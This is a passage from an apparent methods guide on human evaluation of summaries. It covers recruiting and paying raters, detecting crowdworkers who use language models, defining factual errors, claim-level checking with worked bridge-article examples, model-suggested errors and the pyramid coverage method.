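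The experiment was too small to show whether the selected workers judged like experts. On 50 questions that both groups answered, the correlation between them was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The selection may have found people who interpret the task in the same way, but a shared interpretation can be wrong, as with SummEval's crowdworkers. Researchers should include items with known answers in the main study too, to measure correctness directly.

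The selection cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers selected. The price was low partly because the first test paid $1, or $2 an hour by the researchers' own figures, and 174 of the 200 people earned nothing more. Researchers should pay the normal rate for time spent on tests. They can also hire workers whom a company has already screened. Eight from CloudResearch reached an alpha of 0.51 on the same task at a similar cost per worker.

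### When precautions fail

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, took most of the usual precautions and still got poor data. They studied short advertisements that language models had written from hotel descriptions. They hired 124 native English speakers with approval rates above 90% through Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. They ran three pilots and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. Each person compared ten advertisements with the descriptions and marked any errors. The work cost almost £800.

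Only 24% passed the checks, even though at least one was easy. It described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. The company's own experts then reviewed 60 of the marked errors, 20 of each of three types, and found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse with long descriptions. The researchers suspect that people who could not quickly find a statement in the description marked it as unsupported, although the instructions had encouraged them to use the search function.

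They conclude from one study of hotel advertisements that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements. That is a narrow basis for such a general rule, but the study does show that a bonus and a good approval record are not enough to ensure careful rating. It also shows that careless raters can report errors that don't exist as well as miss real ones. Such false reports would most lower the scores of systems whose summaries draw on details deep in the source.

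### Pilot and qualification test

A pilot with a few raters and perhaps ten inputs shows how long the task takes and where the instructions are unclear. Schmidtová and colleagues found in their pilot that long and short descriptions needed different amounts of time, so they ran them as separate jobs. Gillick and Liu abandoned a pairwise format after finding that the same worker's choices often contradicted each other. Bad data is often the researchers' fault. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review of language tasks on Mechanical Turk which found that 28% of the tasks had flawed, vague or insufficient instructions and about 25% had technical problems.

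The qualification test should use texts from outside the study, with planted errors so that the right answers are known. For the article about the bridge, researchers could write a good summary and then make flawed versions of it, including one that gives the wrong month for the closure, one that leaves out the closure, and one that repeats a sentence. A candidate who lowers the fluency score because of the wrong month has not understood that the criteria are separate. The test also needs some summaries without errors, to catch people who mark too much, as many of Schmidtová and colleagues' raters did.

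A test must be long enough that people who guess rarely pass. Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no questions has a 19% chance of getting at least four right. With ten questions and a pass mark of nine, the chance falls to about 1%. The test should leave out questions about overall preference, because they have no right answer and would select people who share the researchers' taste.

### Training with feedback

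Clark and colleagues tested three short forms of training on new groups of crowdworkers, 1,170 people in all. One group read advice on what to look for. Another practised on three texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The third did the same with pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-3. Accuracy was 52%, 55% and 53% respectively, compared with 50% without training, and only practice on single texts made a statistically significant difference overall. It also raised the share of reasons people gave that concerned content from 25% to 50%, so three examples apparently changed what people paid attention to, though they didn't make them good at the task.

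More practice would probably help. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their scores settled, while most of the crowdworkers scored only one or two. Researchers can have raters practise on a similar number of texts, ranging from poor to excellent, and leave those scores out of the analysis. Feedback should explain the definitions ("the article gives a different month, so this is a factual error") and never suggest which style to prefer.

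### Attention checks and timing

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which had people label online posts about well-being, put three attention checks in every set of 30 posts. Each check was an instruction to select a particular label, and the researchers discarded the set if the rater failed two of the three. These checks show only that raters are reading. Planting an obvious error in the text also shows whether they are comparing it with its source. Researchers should decide on the exclusion rule before they see the results.

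Working times are useful if researchers measure them properly. Mechanical Turk reported that one worker in Karpinska and colleagues' study took an average of 360 seconds per story, but the worker had opened several tasks at once, and the average time between submissions was 22 seconds. Excluding workers whose median time was below 40 seconds removed about 42% of the ratings in a typical experiment.

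A compulsory wait does little to make people read. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before responding. At 130 words a minute, the reading speed that Zhang and colleagues assume, two 100-word answers take about 90 seconds to read, so a worker could skim both and still satisfy the rule.

### Pay

Paying per item rewards speed, so researchers should base the rate on the time careful raters took in the pilot. Schmidtová and colleagues paid everyone £8 an hour and added £4.60 an hour for those who passed the checks. *TuringAdvice* (2020), an evaluation of machine-written advice, paid crowdworkers at least $15 an hour, gave them an entrance exam and feedback, and presented the task as a way to help people. Many of the workers said they enjoyed the work.

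Gillick and Liu had to reject more work when they paid 10 cents a summary than when they paid 7. They suggest that the lower rate attracted people who were less interested in money. This was an informal comparison of two very low rates, so it doesn't justify paying raters badly. A more serious problem is that they warned workers they would reject scores far from the average. This encourages raters to guess what others will say and penalizes unusual but sincere opinions. Bonuses should depend on how well raters do on items with known answers.

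### Limits on work and changes over time

Without a limit on how many judgements each person can make, a few people can dominate a study. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, a handful of very productive crowdworkers rated over half of the stories. Wu and Aji allowed at most 20 judgements per person, and the average was 14. A low limit brings in more people's opinions but gives each rater less practice. It makes most sense when a study makes claims about readers in general. Trained experts can do more, in several short sessions, as long as each of them judges all the systems.

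Raters' standards can change as they work. The teachers who rated stories for Karpinska and colleagues said they had to readjust their scale when they moved on to the GPT-2 stories, which were much worse. Researchers can watch for such changes by including the same few texts at the beginning, middle and end. If a summary that averaged 4 in the first session averages 3.4 in the last, the raters have become stricter or more tired, and they need a break or a reminder of the definitions. Mixing the systems' texts in random order throughout keeps such changes from favouring any one system.

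### Raters who let AI answer

A crowdworker can now give the whole task to a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some. The paper also cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

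These figures are for written answers, and the rate for simple choices may be different. AI use is also harder to detect in choices. The two most common warning signs in the survey were a style typical of AI and unusually fast work, and a rater who only selects "Summary B" leaves no writing to examine. Attention checks do not help much either. Gemma 3 and o3-mini, two of the language models that Schmidtová and colleagues tried, passed the check on the Dubai hotel, so a rater who copied everything into a model might have done better than most of the people in the study.

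If many raters consult the same model, the usual reliability statistics could improve because the raters' answers will agree more closely. The ranking will look more stable, but it will reflect the model's preferences. Very high agreement on a question of taste is therefore suspicious.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI in its instructions, blocked known browser agents (programs that operate web pages for a user), and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. A rater could still photograph the screen. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning against AI may give some people the idea of using it. Nine of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use had workers who disclosed it voluntarily, so it is worth asking raters at the end whether they used AI and promising that the answer will not affect their payment. When a lot depends on the result, the safest option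 is a supervised session with raters the researchers know.

### Poor work and real differences

Low agreement can mean that raters were careless or that they wanted different things. Karpinska and colleagues had the same three teachers rate GPT-2 stories on every criterion. The teachers' agreement (alpha) was 0.54 on relevance to the prompt and −0.07 on how enjoyable a story was. Their agreement on relevance suggests that they were reading the stories, so their disagreement about enjoyment was probably a matter of taste.

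Researchers should exclude raters for how they worked, not for what they preferred. Good grounds include impossible reading times, failed checks and the same answer to every question. Disagreement with the majority counts only when the question has a right answer. Even the importance of information, which seems fairly objective, leaves room for opinion. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a study in which people selected the most important sentences in news articles, and a majority agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article.

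Sometimes raters differ because they need different things, as with the journalist and the commuter who want summaries of different lengths. If the raters' written reasons show such a split, researchers should report the groups separately or recruit only the kind of reader the system is for.

### Panels balanced by age, country or politics

When tastes differ between groups, the make-up of the panel can decide which system wins. Suppose 70% of readers under 40 prefer system A to system B, but 40% of older readers do. A panel in which 80% of raters are under 40 would give A a win rate of 64%. If 30% of the actual readers are under 40, A's win rate among them is 49%. Researchers can recruit raters in the same proportions as the actual readers, or weight the raters' answers afterwards to match. The same applies to raters' politics when they judge summaries of political news.

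Averaging ratings from a balanced panel can still hide a minority's view, because larger groups have more influence on the average. Gehrmann and colleagues cite research showing that combining raters' answers leaves some groups' opinions under-represented. The researchers recommend publishing each rater's answers along with information about their background. Results for small groups are also imprecise. If 60 raters are spread evenly over three age groups and three countries, each combination of age group and country has fewer than seven people on average.

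When Karpinska and colleagues gave the human-written stories to crowdworkers from countries where English is not the main language, the average coherence rating was 3.45, compared with 3.92 to 4.11 among workers from English-speaking countries. The two groups may have different tastes, or the first may have had trouble with the English. Testing every worker's English would help to separate these explanations. It would also be fairer than excluding whole countries, and harder to evade, since some workers use software that disguises their location.

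Balancing a panel makes it more representative but does not make the raters better at finding errors. If a panel matches the population by age, country and politics, its ratings are good evidence of which medical summary the public prefers, but a doctor or pharmacist still has to check whether the summary gives the right dose.

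## Judging whether a text is factually accurate

Judging whether a text is accurate is a different task from saying which text one prefers. A doctor checking a medical summary, for example, has to look up each statement, such as a dose, and decide whether it is right. Two careful people will often reach different verdicts unless the researchers have specified what to check the text against, what counts as an error, and how much text each verdict covers.

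### The source document or the world

A summary can be faithful to its source but false, for example when it repeats a newspaper's mistake about the year a bridge opened. For summaries, the source document is usually a better standard than real-world facts, because a summary should convey its source and raters have everything they need on the screen. Chatbot answers often have no source document, so raters have to check them against real-world facts.

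Ordinary raters find it hard to judge whether a text is factually accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people from Prolific used web searches to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters agreed with a higher-quality group of raters 75.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote on each sentence agreed with that group 80.6% of the time. The Prolific raters had passed a general screening but not a fact-checking test, so people trained in fact-checking would probably do better.

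The standard can also change which texts look accurate. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four automatic methods split each summary into claims and looked for evidence in outside sources. The human summaries scored slightly higher on average. But when only the original document counted as evidence, the human summaries in one collection, SciNews, fell below the models' average. Liu and colleagues attribute this to background that human writers add to help readers, which may be true even if it isn't in the original document.

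The instructions for SciNews invited the models to explain technical terms, while the instructions for the other four collections forbade outside information. The standard for accuracy should match the instructions. If a system may explain technical terms, raters can check those explanations against reference works and everything else against the source.

### What counts as an error

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state, strongly imply or logically entail it. Suppose an article says a bridge closure starts in April and doesn't mention the cost. A summary that says May contradicts the article. A summary that puts the cost at two million dollars makes an unsupported addition, even if that figure is correct.

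A statement can also mislead by ignoring its context in the source. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives the example of a conversation about a singer's performance of the national anthem. One speaker jokes that the best part is how the singer acts as if she nailed it, but the summary reports that this speaker likes the performance. The paper also describes statements that would have been correct if the summary had not left out an important detail. If the instructions count misleading omissions as errors, a workable test is whether the summary would lead the reader to believe something that the source shows to be false.

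Recording contradictions and unsupported additions separately is useful because readers may mind one more than the other. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), two people labelled 269 sentences from news summaries as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A fourth label covered sentences that contained no facts beyond details such as the article's publication data. Raters need an option like this because a sentence such as "Would you like to learn more?" is neither right nor wrong. The two people agreed on 87% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.67.

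### Inference and common knowledge

Many disputes concern statements that the source suggests but doesn't confirm. In one of Ferracane and colleagues' conversations, Greg and Betsy argue about who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". The conversation never confirms this, though most readers would assume it.

Ferracane and colleagues found that about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller language model, were plausible guesses of this kind. The share was 1% for BART, an older model. Accepting such guesses would therefore lower the newer models' error counts by more than a third and barely change BART's. The researchers think these guesses may be reasonable in a summary of casual conversation. They are more dangerous in a summary of a medical appointment, where a model might conclude from talk about blood sugar that the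 patient has diabetes.

A strict test is to ask, "Could everything in the source be true and this statement still be false?" For example, if the source doesn't say how Johnny is related to a couple, calling him "their son" fails the test because he could be their nephew. Researchers who want to allow harmless guesses can include that exception in the instructions, with examples.

Common knowledge also causes disagreement among raters who follow the usual instructions. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) discusses an article which mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary of the article says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Raters who follow golf know that the winner gets a green jacket and will call the sentence supported. Others will call it an error because the article doesn't mention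 six Masters wins.

Ding and colleagues give such sentences their own label. A rater first decides whether the sentence contains any facts, and then whether the document supports it. If the document doesn't support it, the rater decides whether the document contradicts it and, if not, whether outside knowledge would supply the missing support. Two graduate students used this procedure on 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by several models.

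| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document contains the same information, perhaps in other words | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The sentence follows from the document, which does not spell it out | 13% |
| Fabricated or contradicting | Neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it, or the document rules it out | 15% |
| Out-dependent | It follows only with the help of outside knowledge | 9% |
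| Ambiguous | The verdict depends on how one reads the sentence or the document | Under 1% |

In one of the ambiguous sentences, a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports the sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Raters recorded a verdict for each reading instead of choosing between them.

About 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, then a leading model, were fabricated or contradicting, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. The error rate could therefore be anywhere between 6% and 22%, depending on how raters treated the second group. The new labels make this range visible, but evaluators must still decide whether a summary may say that someone won the Masters when the source mentions only a green jacket. For a general news summary, it is reasonable to accept knowledge that nearly every intended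 reader has, and to publish the error rate with and without the out-dependent sentences.

Instructions should also cover exaggeration, such as turning "may" into "will". In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked as unsupported 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted. The researchers think the model applied their criterion for overstated claims more strictly than the annotator did. Ding and colleagues instruct model judges that a summary may be weaker or less certain than its source but never stronger, and the same rule would suit human judges.

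Their rule for quotations is more questionable. If the document names the person it quotes, a summary may present what that person said as fact. It has to preserve uncertainty only when the claim is anonymous. This works when an engineer gives the length of a bridge, but if a minister says the bridge is safe, the summary should attribute that claim to the minister.

### Whole texts, sentences, claims or marked words

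Raters can give one verdict on a whole summary, or one on each sentence or claim. They can also mark the words that are wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on one example. In the source text, Philips sold more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigated the company for a month and then let it continue operating. In the summary, Amazon had record sales, and the police ordered it to cease operations after a month's investigation.

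The three errors in the summary are the wrong company, the unsupported record and the invented order. A verdict on the whole summary would show only that something is wrong. Splitting it into claims gives more detail, but the wrong company name affects several claims, so one mistake counts more than once. If raters mark words instead, they have to decide whether to mark "record", "record number" or "record number of sales". In Schmidtová and colleagues' study of hotel advertisements, two people marked passages that overlapped very little. Peisakhovsky and colleagues instead ask for a short description of each error, such as "The text is about Philips, not Amazon." Descriptions are slower to write but much easier for another person to check.

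Krishna and colleagues tested whether raters are more consistent when they judge a summary in smaller units. They found that 37 of 44 papers that had people evaluate long summaries had used a single judgement of the whole summary. They collected two sets of scores for 120 summaries, most about 200 words long, of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. For one set, three raters scored each whole summary. For the other, three raters gave a yes or no for each short unit, usually a clause, and the summary's score was the share of units with a yes.

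On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters of the same story summary was 18.5 for whole-summary scores and 6.8 for the clause method. For the biomedical articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 for summaries by models that could not copy long phrases. Some of the improvement occurs because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single score. The two methods also had different raters. But both methods ranked the systems in the same order, and the clause method showed where the errors were.

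Checking every clause is expensive, so the researchers also estimated the effect of having each rater check only a random half of each summary. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full check did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. Giving each rater a different half worked better than giving them all the same one.

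Partial checking suits summaries with many errors. If a summary has a single wrong clause, a rater who checks half of it has a 50% chance of seeing the error. Krishna and colleagues considered this a minor problem because the systems of 2023 made many mistakes. With more accurate systems, checking half of each summary can still estimate the share of wrong clauses, but it can't show how many summaries are free of errors.

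Raters can usually judge short news summaries one sentence at a time, as long as they describe each error they find. Judging each claim separately works better when sentences contain a lot of information, because a rater may confirm the first half of a long sentence and overlook the second.

### Evidence and verdicts

Raters who must cite evidence can't judge a statement only by whether it sounds right. Ding and colleagues required raters to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning for every sentence they called unfaithful, and to give a web address for every sentence that depended on outside knowledge. Their software also rejected labels that were inconsistent with a rater's earlier answers, such as "explicitly supported" after answering that the document did not support the sentence. A second person then reviewed each label.

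When raters must copy the sentence that supports a claim, they may find it easier to report an error than to keep searching, because an unsupported claim leaves them nothing to copy. They should therefore note where they looked before they mark a claim as unsupported. Schmidtová and colleagues suspected that their raters reported an error whenever the search took too long.

Software can highlight the passages that seem relevant, but this did not make raters more accurate in a test by Krishna and colleagues. They inserted errors into 50 clauses, left another 50 unchanged and had raters check them with or without highlights. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them. Highlighting passages that the researchers had picked by hand did not improve accuracy either. The median time per clause was 41 seconds without highlights and 48 seconds with automatic ones. Highlights saved time only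 at the start, when raters did not yet know the story.

Most of the raters who commented said they had to read the whole document, because highlighted passages could leave out who a pronoun referred to. Nearly all of them also searched for keywords. It makes sense to have each rater read the source once and then check all its summaries, with a search box and optional highlights.

### A four-sentence summary

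Suppose this is the article about the bridge:

> The city council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge for six months from April, so that contractors can repair its rusted supports. The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. The nearest other crossing is three miles away.

A system writes this summary:

> The city council has voted to close the bridge for six months. Repairs to its rusted supports will start in May. The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. Drivers will face long delays.

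The standard is the article alone, and the unit is a single claim. Two raters work separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge | "voted on Tuesday to close the bridge" | Supported | Supported |
| The closure will last six months | "for six months" | Supported | Supported |
| The supports are rusted and need repair | "repair its rusted supports" | Supported | Supported |
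| Repairs will start in May | "from April" | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | "opened in 1931" | Supported | Supported |
| It carries 9,000 vehicles a day | "carries 9,000 vehicles a day" | Supported | Supported |
| Drivers will face long delays | "three miles away" | Supported | Unsupported |

The raters disagree about whether the article supports the claim about delays. Rater 1 infers delays because 9,000 vehicles will have to make a detour, but Rater 2 finds nothing in the article about how long the detour will take. Under the strict test, the claim is unsupported, because the detour could be quick even if everything in the article is true. If the instructions had allowed likely consequences, Rater 1 would have been right. In either case, the raters can settle the disagreement by applying a rule, and the researchers can add the example to the instructions.

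The raters agreed on six of the seven claims and on three of the four sentences. They also agreed that the summary as a whole contains an error, since it gives the wrong month. Researchers who had asked only about the whole summary would not have learned that their raters understood inference differently. Researchers should keep the original verdicts as well as the settled ones.

### Combining the verdicts

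In the settled version, five of seven claims are supported (71%) and two of four sentences are free of errors (50%), but the summary as a whole fails. All three results are correct, so a report that gives an accuracy score has to specify the unit (claim, sentence or whole summary).

The share of supported claims shows how much of a text one can rely on. Marking each summary as a whole pass or fail shows how often readers get a text without errors, but longer texts are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a summary with seven claims has an 87% chance of being free of errors, and one with twenty claims has a 67% chance. A wordy system can therefore have a lower pass rate without making more mistakes per claim. With either measure, a misspelled street name counts as much as a wrong dose, so it helps to have raters mark which errors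 are serious.

People who give a single verdict on a whole summary don't necessarily fail it for one error, even when the definition requires it. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined this in four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Five language models judged each sentence separately. The researchers then compared the human labels with each model's average score across the sentences and with its lowest score, which fails a summary for one bad sentence. The human labels correlated better with the average for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

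In some summaries that people had called faithful, all five models had flagged either the same sentence or at least one sentence each. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries called faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed errors in 61 of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people tend to accept a summary when most of it is right. But some raters may have missed the errors, and the correlations can't show whether they missed them or tolerated them. Asking for a verdict on each sentence helps with both problems, because raters have to look at every sentence and the researchers apply the strict rule themselves.

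Researchers also need a rule for combining raters' judgments. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two datasets with different rules. In the first, a sentence is consistent with its source if two of three experts say so. The second uses Fabbri and colleagues' ratings and counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5. If one of the three experts sees an error, the summary can pass under the first rule but fails under the second.

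A majority vote works well against raters' careless mistakes, but it can overrule the only rater who noticed a real error in the text. It is better to show that rater's evidence to the others and have them accept or reject it with a reason.

### Errors that raters miss

Krishna and colleagues used a qualification test in which half the clauses contained planted errors, such as a swapped name or an added "not". Mechanical Turk crowdworkers with the site's "Master" qualification were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. Agreement among three raters, measured by kappa, was 0.15 for the crowdworkers and 0.71 for the freelancers. Nine freelancers took the test, and the researchers hired the six who scored at least 85%.

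Real errors may be harder to see than planted ones. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used real errors from language models' summaries of 32 short stories by amateur writers on Reddit, most of them less than a page long. Three of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic summarized each story, which gave 96 summaries. Raters answered the question "Is the information in the summary consistent with the story?" They had to look for misrepresented or unsupported details and ignore commentary, such as a remark that the story is about friendship.

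The researchers first had four crowdworkers and four freelancers judge whole summaries, and counted a summary as faithful if at least three of the four in a group agreed that it was. The crowdworkers called 97% of the summaries faithful and the freelancers 64%. The researchers did the same task themselves and called 45% faithful. These figures seem to come from only 33 of the 96 summaries, because the paper's appendix gives the same 64% and 45% for that subset. On all 96, the researchers judged 55% to be faithful. The gap between 97% and 45% is still large, and anyone who relied on the crowdworkers would have thought the accuracy problem was almost solved.

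For the main study, the researchers paid three freelancers who had passed a short test $100 each to judge every sentence of all 96 summaries and explain every error. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.85, and they found errors in 35 summaries.

Three of the authors then labelled the summaries without seeing the freelancers' verdicts. All three agreed on only 46% of the summaries before discussing the rest. Labelling and discussion took about ten hours of work in total. They found errors in 19 summaries that the freelancers had passed, and missed errors in 11 that the freelancers had caught. Only 24 summaries failed both checks.

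The kappa of 0.85 shows that the freelancers missed largely the same errors. Most of these were small. In one story, a girl says "I'll see you tomorrow" to a stray terrier, who decides that his name must be Tomorrow. The summary describes "a small terrier named Tomorrow". This was counted as an error because the reader understands that the dog is mistaken. News articles need less interpretation than stories, so raters may miss fewer errors in news summaries, but high agreement doesn't prove that they do.

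### Errors suggested by a model

Because people overlook errors that are obvious once someone points them out, Subbiah and colleagues also tried giving raters a list of possible errors. GPT-4 wrote the list for each summary, with instructions to find something even if the summary looked fine. Three new freelancers wrote down why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion and then judged the whole summary. They called only 32% of the summaries faithful.

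The authors reviewed these results and added the genuine errors to those from the other two checks. The combined list identified 60 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful. The following counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Check | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly failed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Authors, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
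| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

Suggestions helped people find more errors, including errors in six summaries that both other checks had passed. One of those summaries has the same man reject and insult the main character, but in the story it is his husband who insults her. The suggestions also led people to fail 15 faithful summaries. For example, GPT-4 flagged a summary that called a character named Hope the victim of a curse. The raters agreed because the curse was on Hope's father, but the summary was faithful because Hope also suffers from the curse.

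The table shows zero false alarms for the first two checks because every error they flagged was accepted without review. Only errors flagged by the third check were reviewed, so the zeros don't show that the first two checks are more accurate.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues used a similar method on an older collection of summaries. They had a model suggest as many errors as possible, then decided themselves which ones were real. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier raters had labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. They removed 181 examples in which they could not decide whether a suggestion was right.

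The form of the help matters. Subbiah and colleagues also had four freelancers read a critique by Anthropic's Claude before judging each of 33 summaries. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, was 49%, no better than guessing, compared with 74% for four freelancers without help. Only eight of the 33 summaries were faithful, so these figures are imprecise, but raters could easily stop looking for errors after reading a critique that wrongly describes a summary as faithful.

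Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar effect with answers to questions about science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a model's explanation of each answer. The paragraphs saved time with little loss of accuracy. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so more neutral explanations might have misled people less.

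Jain and colleagues compared several ways of helping raters check the sentences their fact-checking model was least certain about. Raters relied on the model too much when they saw its verdicts, explanations and level of confidence. Showing them search results and quoted evidence without a verdict helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Even this help stopped making a difference as raters gained practice.

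A sensible procedure is to have raters check every summary without help before showing them possible errors from a model. They should accept a suggestion only if they can point to the evidence, and someone else should review what they accept. Adding a few deliberately false suggestions would show how easily the raters are persuaded. All systems need the same treatment, because an extra search for errors in one system's summaries will make it look less accurate than the others. The reviewers should also be aware that a model's reasons can sway them. The people who settled disputed labels for Atasoy and colleagues often sided with the models, but they had read the models' reasons before deciding.

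### Checking before choosing

Asking raters to pick the best summary is a weak test of accuracy. The chosen summary may contain errors, and may even be less accurate than the others, since raters notice style more easily than mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked most of the errors in assertive texts. In Liu and colleagues' study, crowdworkers scored human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries for faithfulness and informativeness, on a five-point scale. But they scored the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. A rater who cares mainly about coherence could therefore choose the less faithful text. These raters still ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases, perhaps because scoring faithfulness separately made them pay more attention to it.

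Evaluators can instead check every summary for factual errors first and let raters choose only among those that pass. Suppose two systems summarize 100 articles. System A writes more attractively, and raters who overlook errors prefer its summaries on 60 articles, but only 70 of A's summaries pass the check, compared with 90 of B's. If the two systems' errors are independent, both summaries pass on 63 articles, and raters prefer A's on 60% of those.

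| Result of the check | Articles | A chosen | B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 63 | 38 | 25 |
| Only A passes | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Only B passes | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Neither passes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 52 |

B now wins by 52 to 45, and three articles have no acceptable summary. The whole table is worth publishing because it shows that readers prefer A's writing when both summaries are accurate, and that B is the safer choice overall.

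One group of people should check the summaries for factual errors and another should choose the ones they prefer, because someone who has just been looking for errors no longer reads a summary as an ordinary reader would. If the study compares two systems, both groups can work at the same time, since the researchers can drop the failed summaries from the count afterwards. With three or more systems, the researchers should finish the checking first or have raters rank all the summaries. If raters pick only a favourite and it fails, the researchers won't know which of the others they would have chosen.

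Researchers have to decide in advance which errors a text can contain and still pass. Requiring no errors makes sense for short summaries of medical advice. Almost every long report might fail that test, so prohibiting only serious errors is more practical for them. The articles on which both summaries pass are probably easier than average, so the preferences may not hold for difficult articles. If there is not enough money to check everything, researchers can thoroughly check a random sample of each system's summaries and publish the pass rates next to the ordinary preferences.

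## Judging coverage against a list of facts

To say which of two summaries covers more of an article, a rater first has to decide what is important in it, and people disagree about this. For *HighRES*, Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019) asked ten crowdworkers to highlight the most important words in each of 50 BBC articles, up to 30 words per article. The workers agreed poorly on which words to highlight (the average kappa was 0.19), and their combined highlights covered 38% of the average article. Two raters may therefore disagree about coverage because they have different facts in mind, even if both read carefully.

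The important facts, or content units, are listed before anyone judges the summaries, so raters decide only whether each summary states each fact. Checking accuracy works in the opposite direction, with raters taking claims from the summary and looking for them in the source.

### The pyramid method

In the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people summarize the same source. Annotators then find the facts in these summaries, treating different wordings of a fact as one unit, and weight each fact by the number of summaries that include it. The weights reflect the idea that a fact is more important if more people recognize it as important (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006, *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*).

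Suppose three people summarize the article about the bridge, and a system's summary states four of the facts they included:

| Fact | Weight | In the system's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge | 3 | Yes |
| The closure will last six months | 3 | No |
| It starts in April | 2 | Yes |
| The supports are rusted and need repair | 2 | Yes |
| The bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day | 1 | Yes |
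| The nearest other crossing is three miles away | 1 | No |

The score is the summary's total weight divided by the most that the same number of facts could earn:

(3 + 2 + 2 + 1) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 2) = 8/10

The summary loses two points because it mentions the traffic instead of the length of the closure.

This score depends on choosing the right facts, however few. A summary containing only the council's vote to close the bridge would get 3/3. To measure how much of the important content a summary contains, researchers can divide the weight of its facts by the total weight of the list, which is 12. The four-fact summary then scores 67% and the one-fact summary 25%.

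The method is expensive because it needs several human summaries of each source and trained annotators to merge the facts. *SCURank* (2026) describes a cheaper version from 2019, in which crowdworkers extract a set number of facts and nobody merges or weights them.

### Atomic content units

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the method to build RoSE, a large collection of rated summaries. They took facts from a single human-written summary of each source, the reference summary, and gave every fact the same weight. They call these facts atomic content units, meaning raters can judge them without splitting them further.

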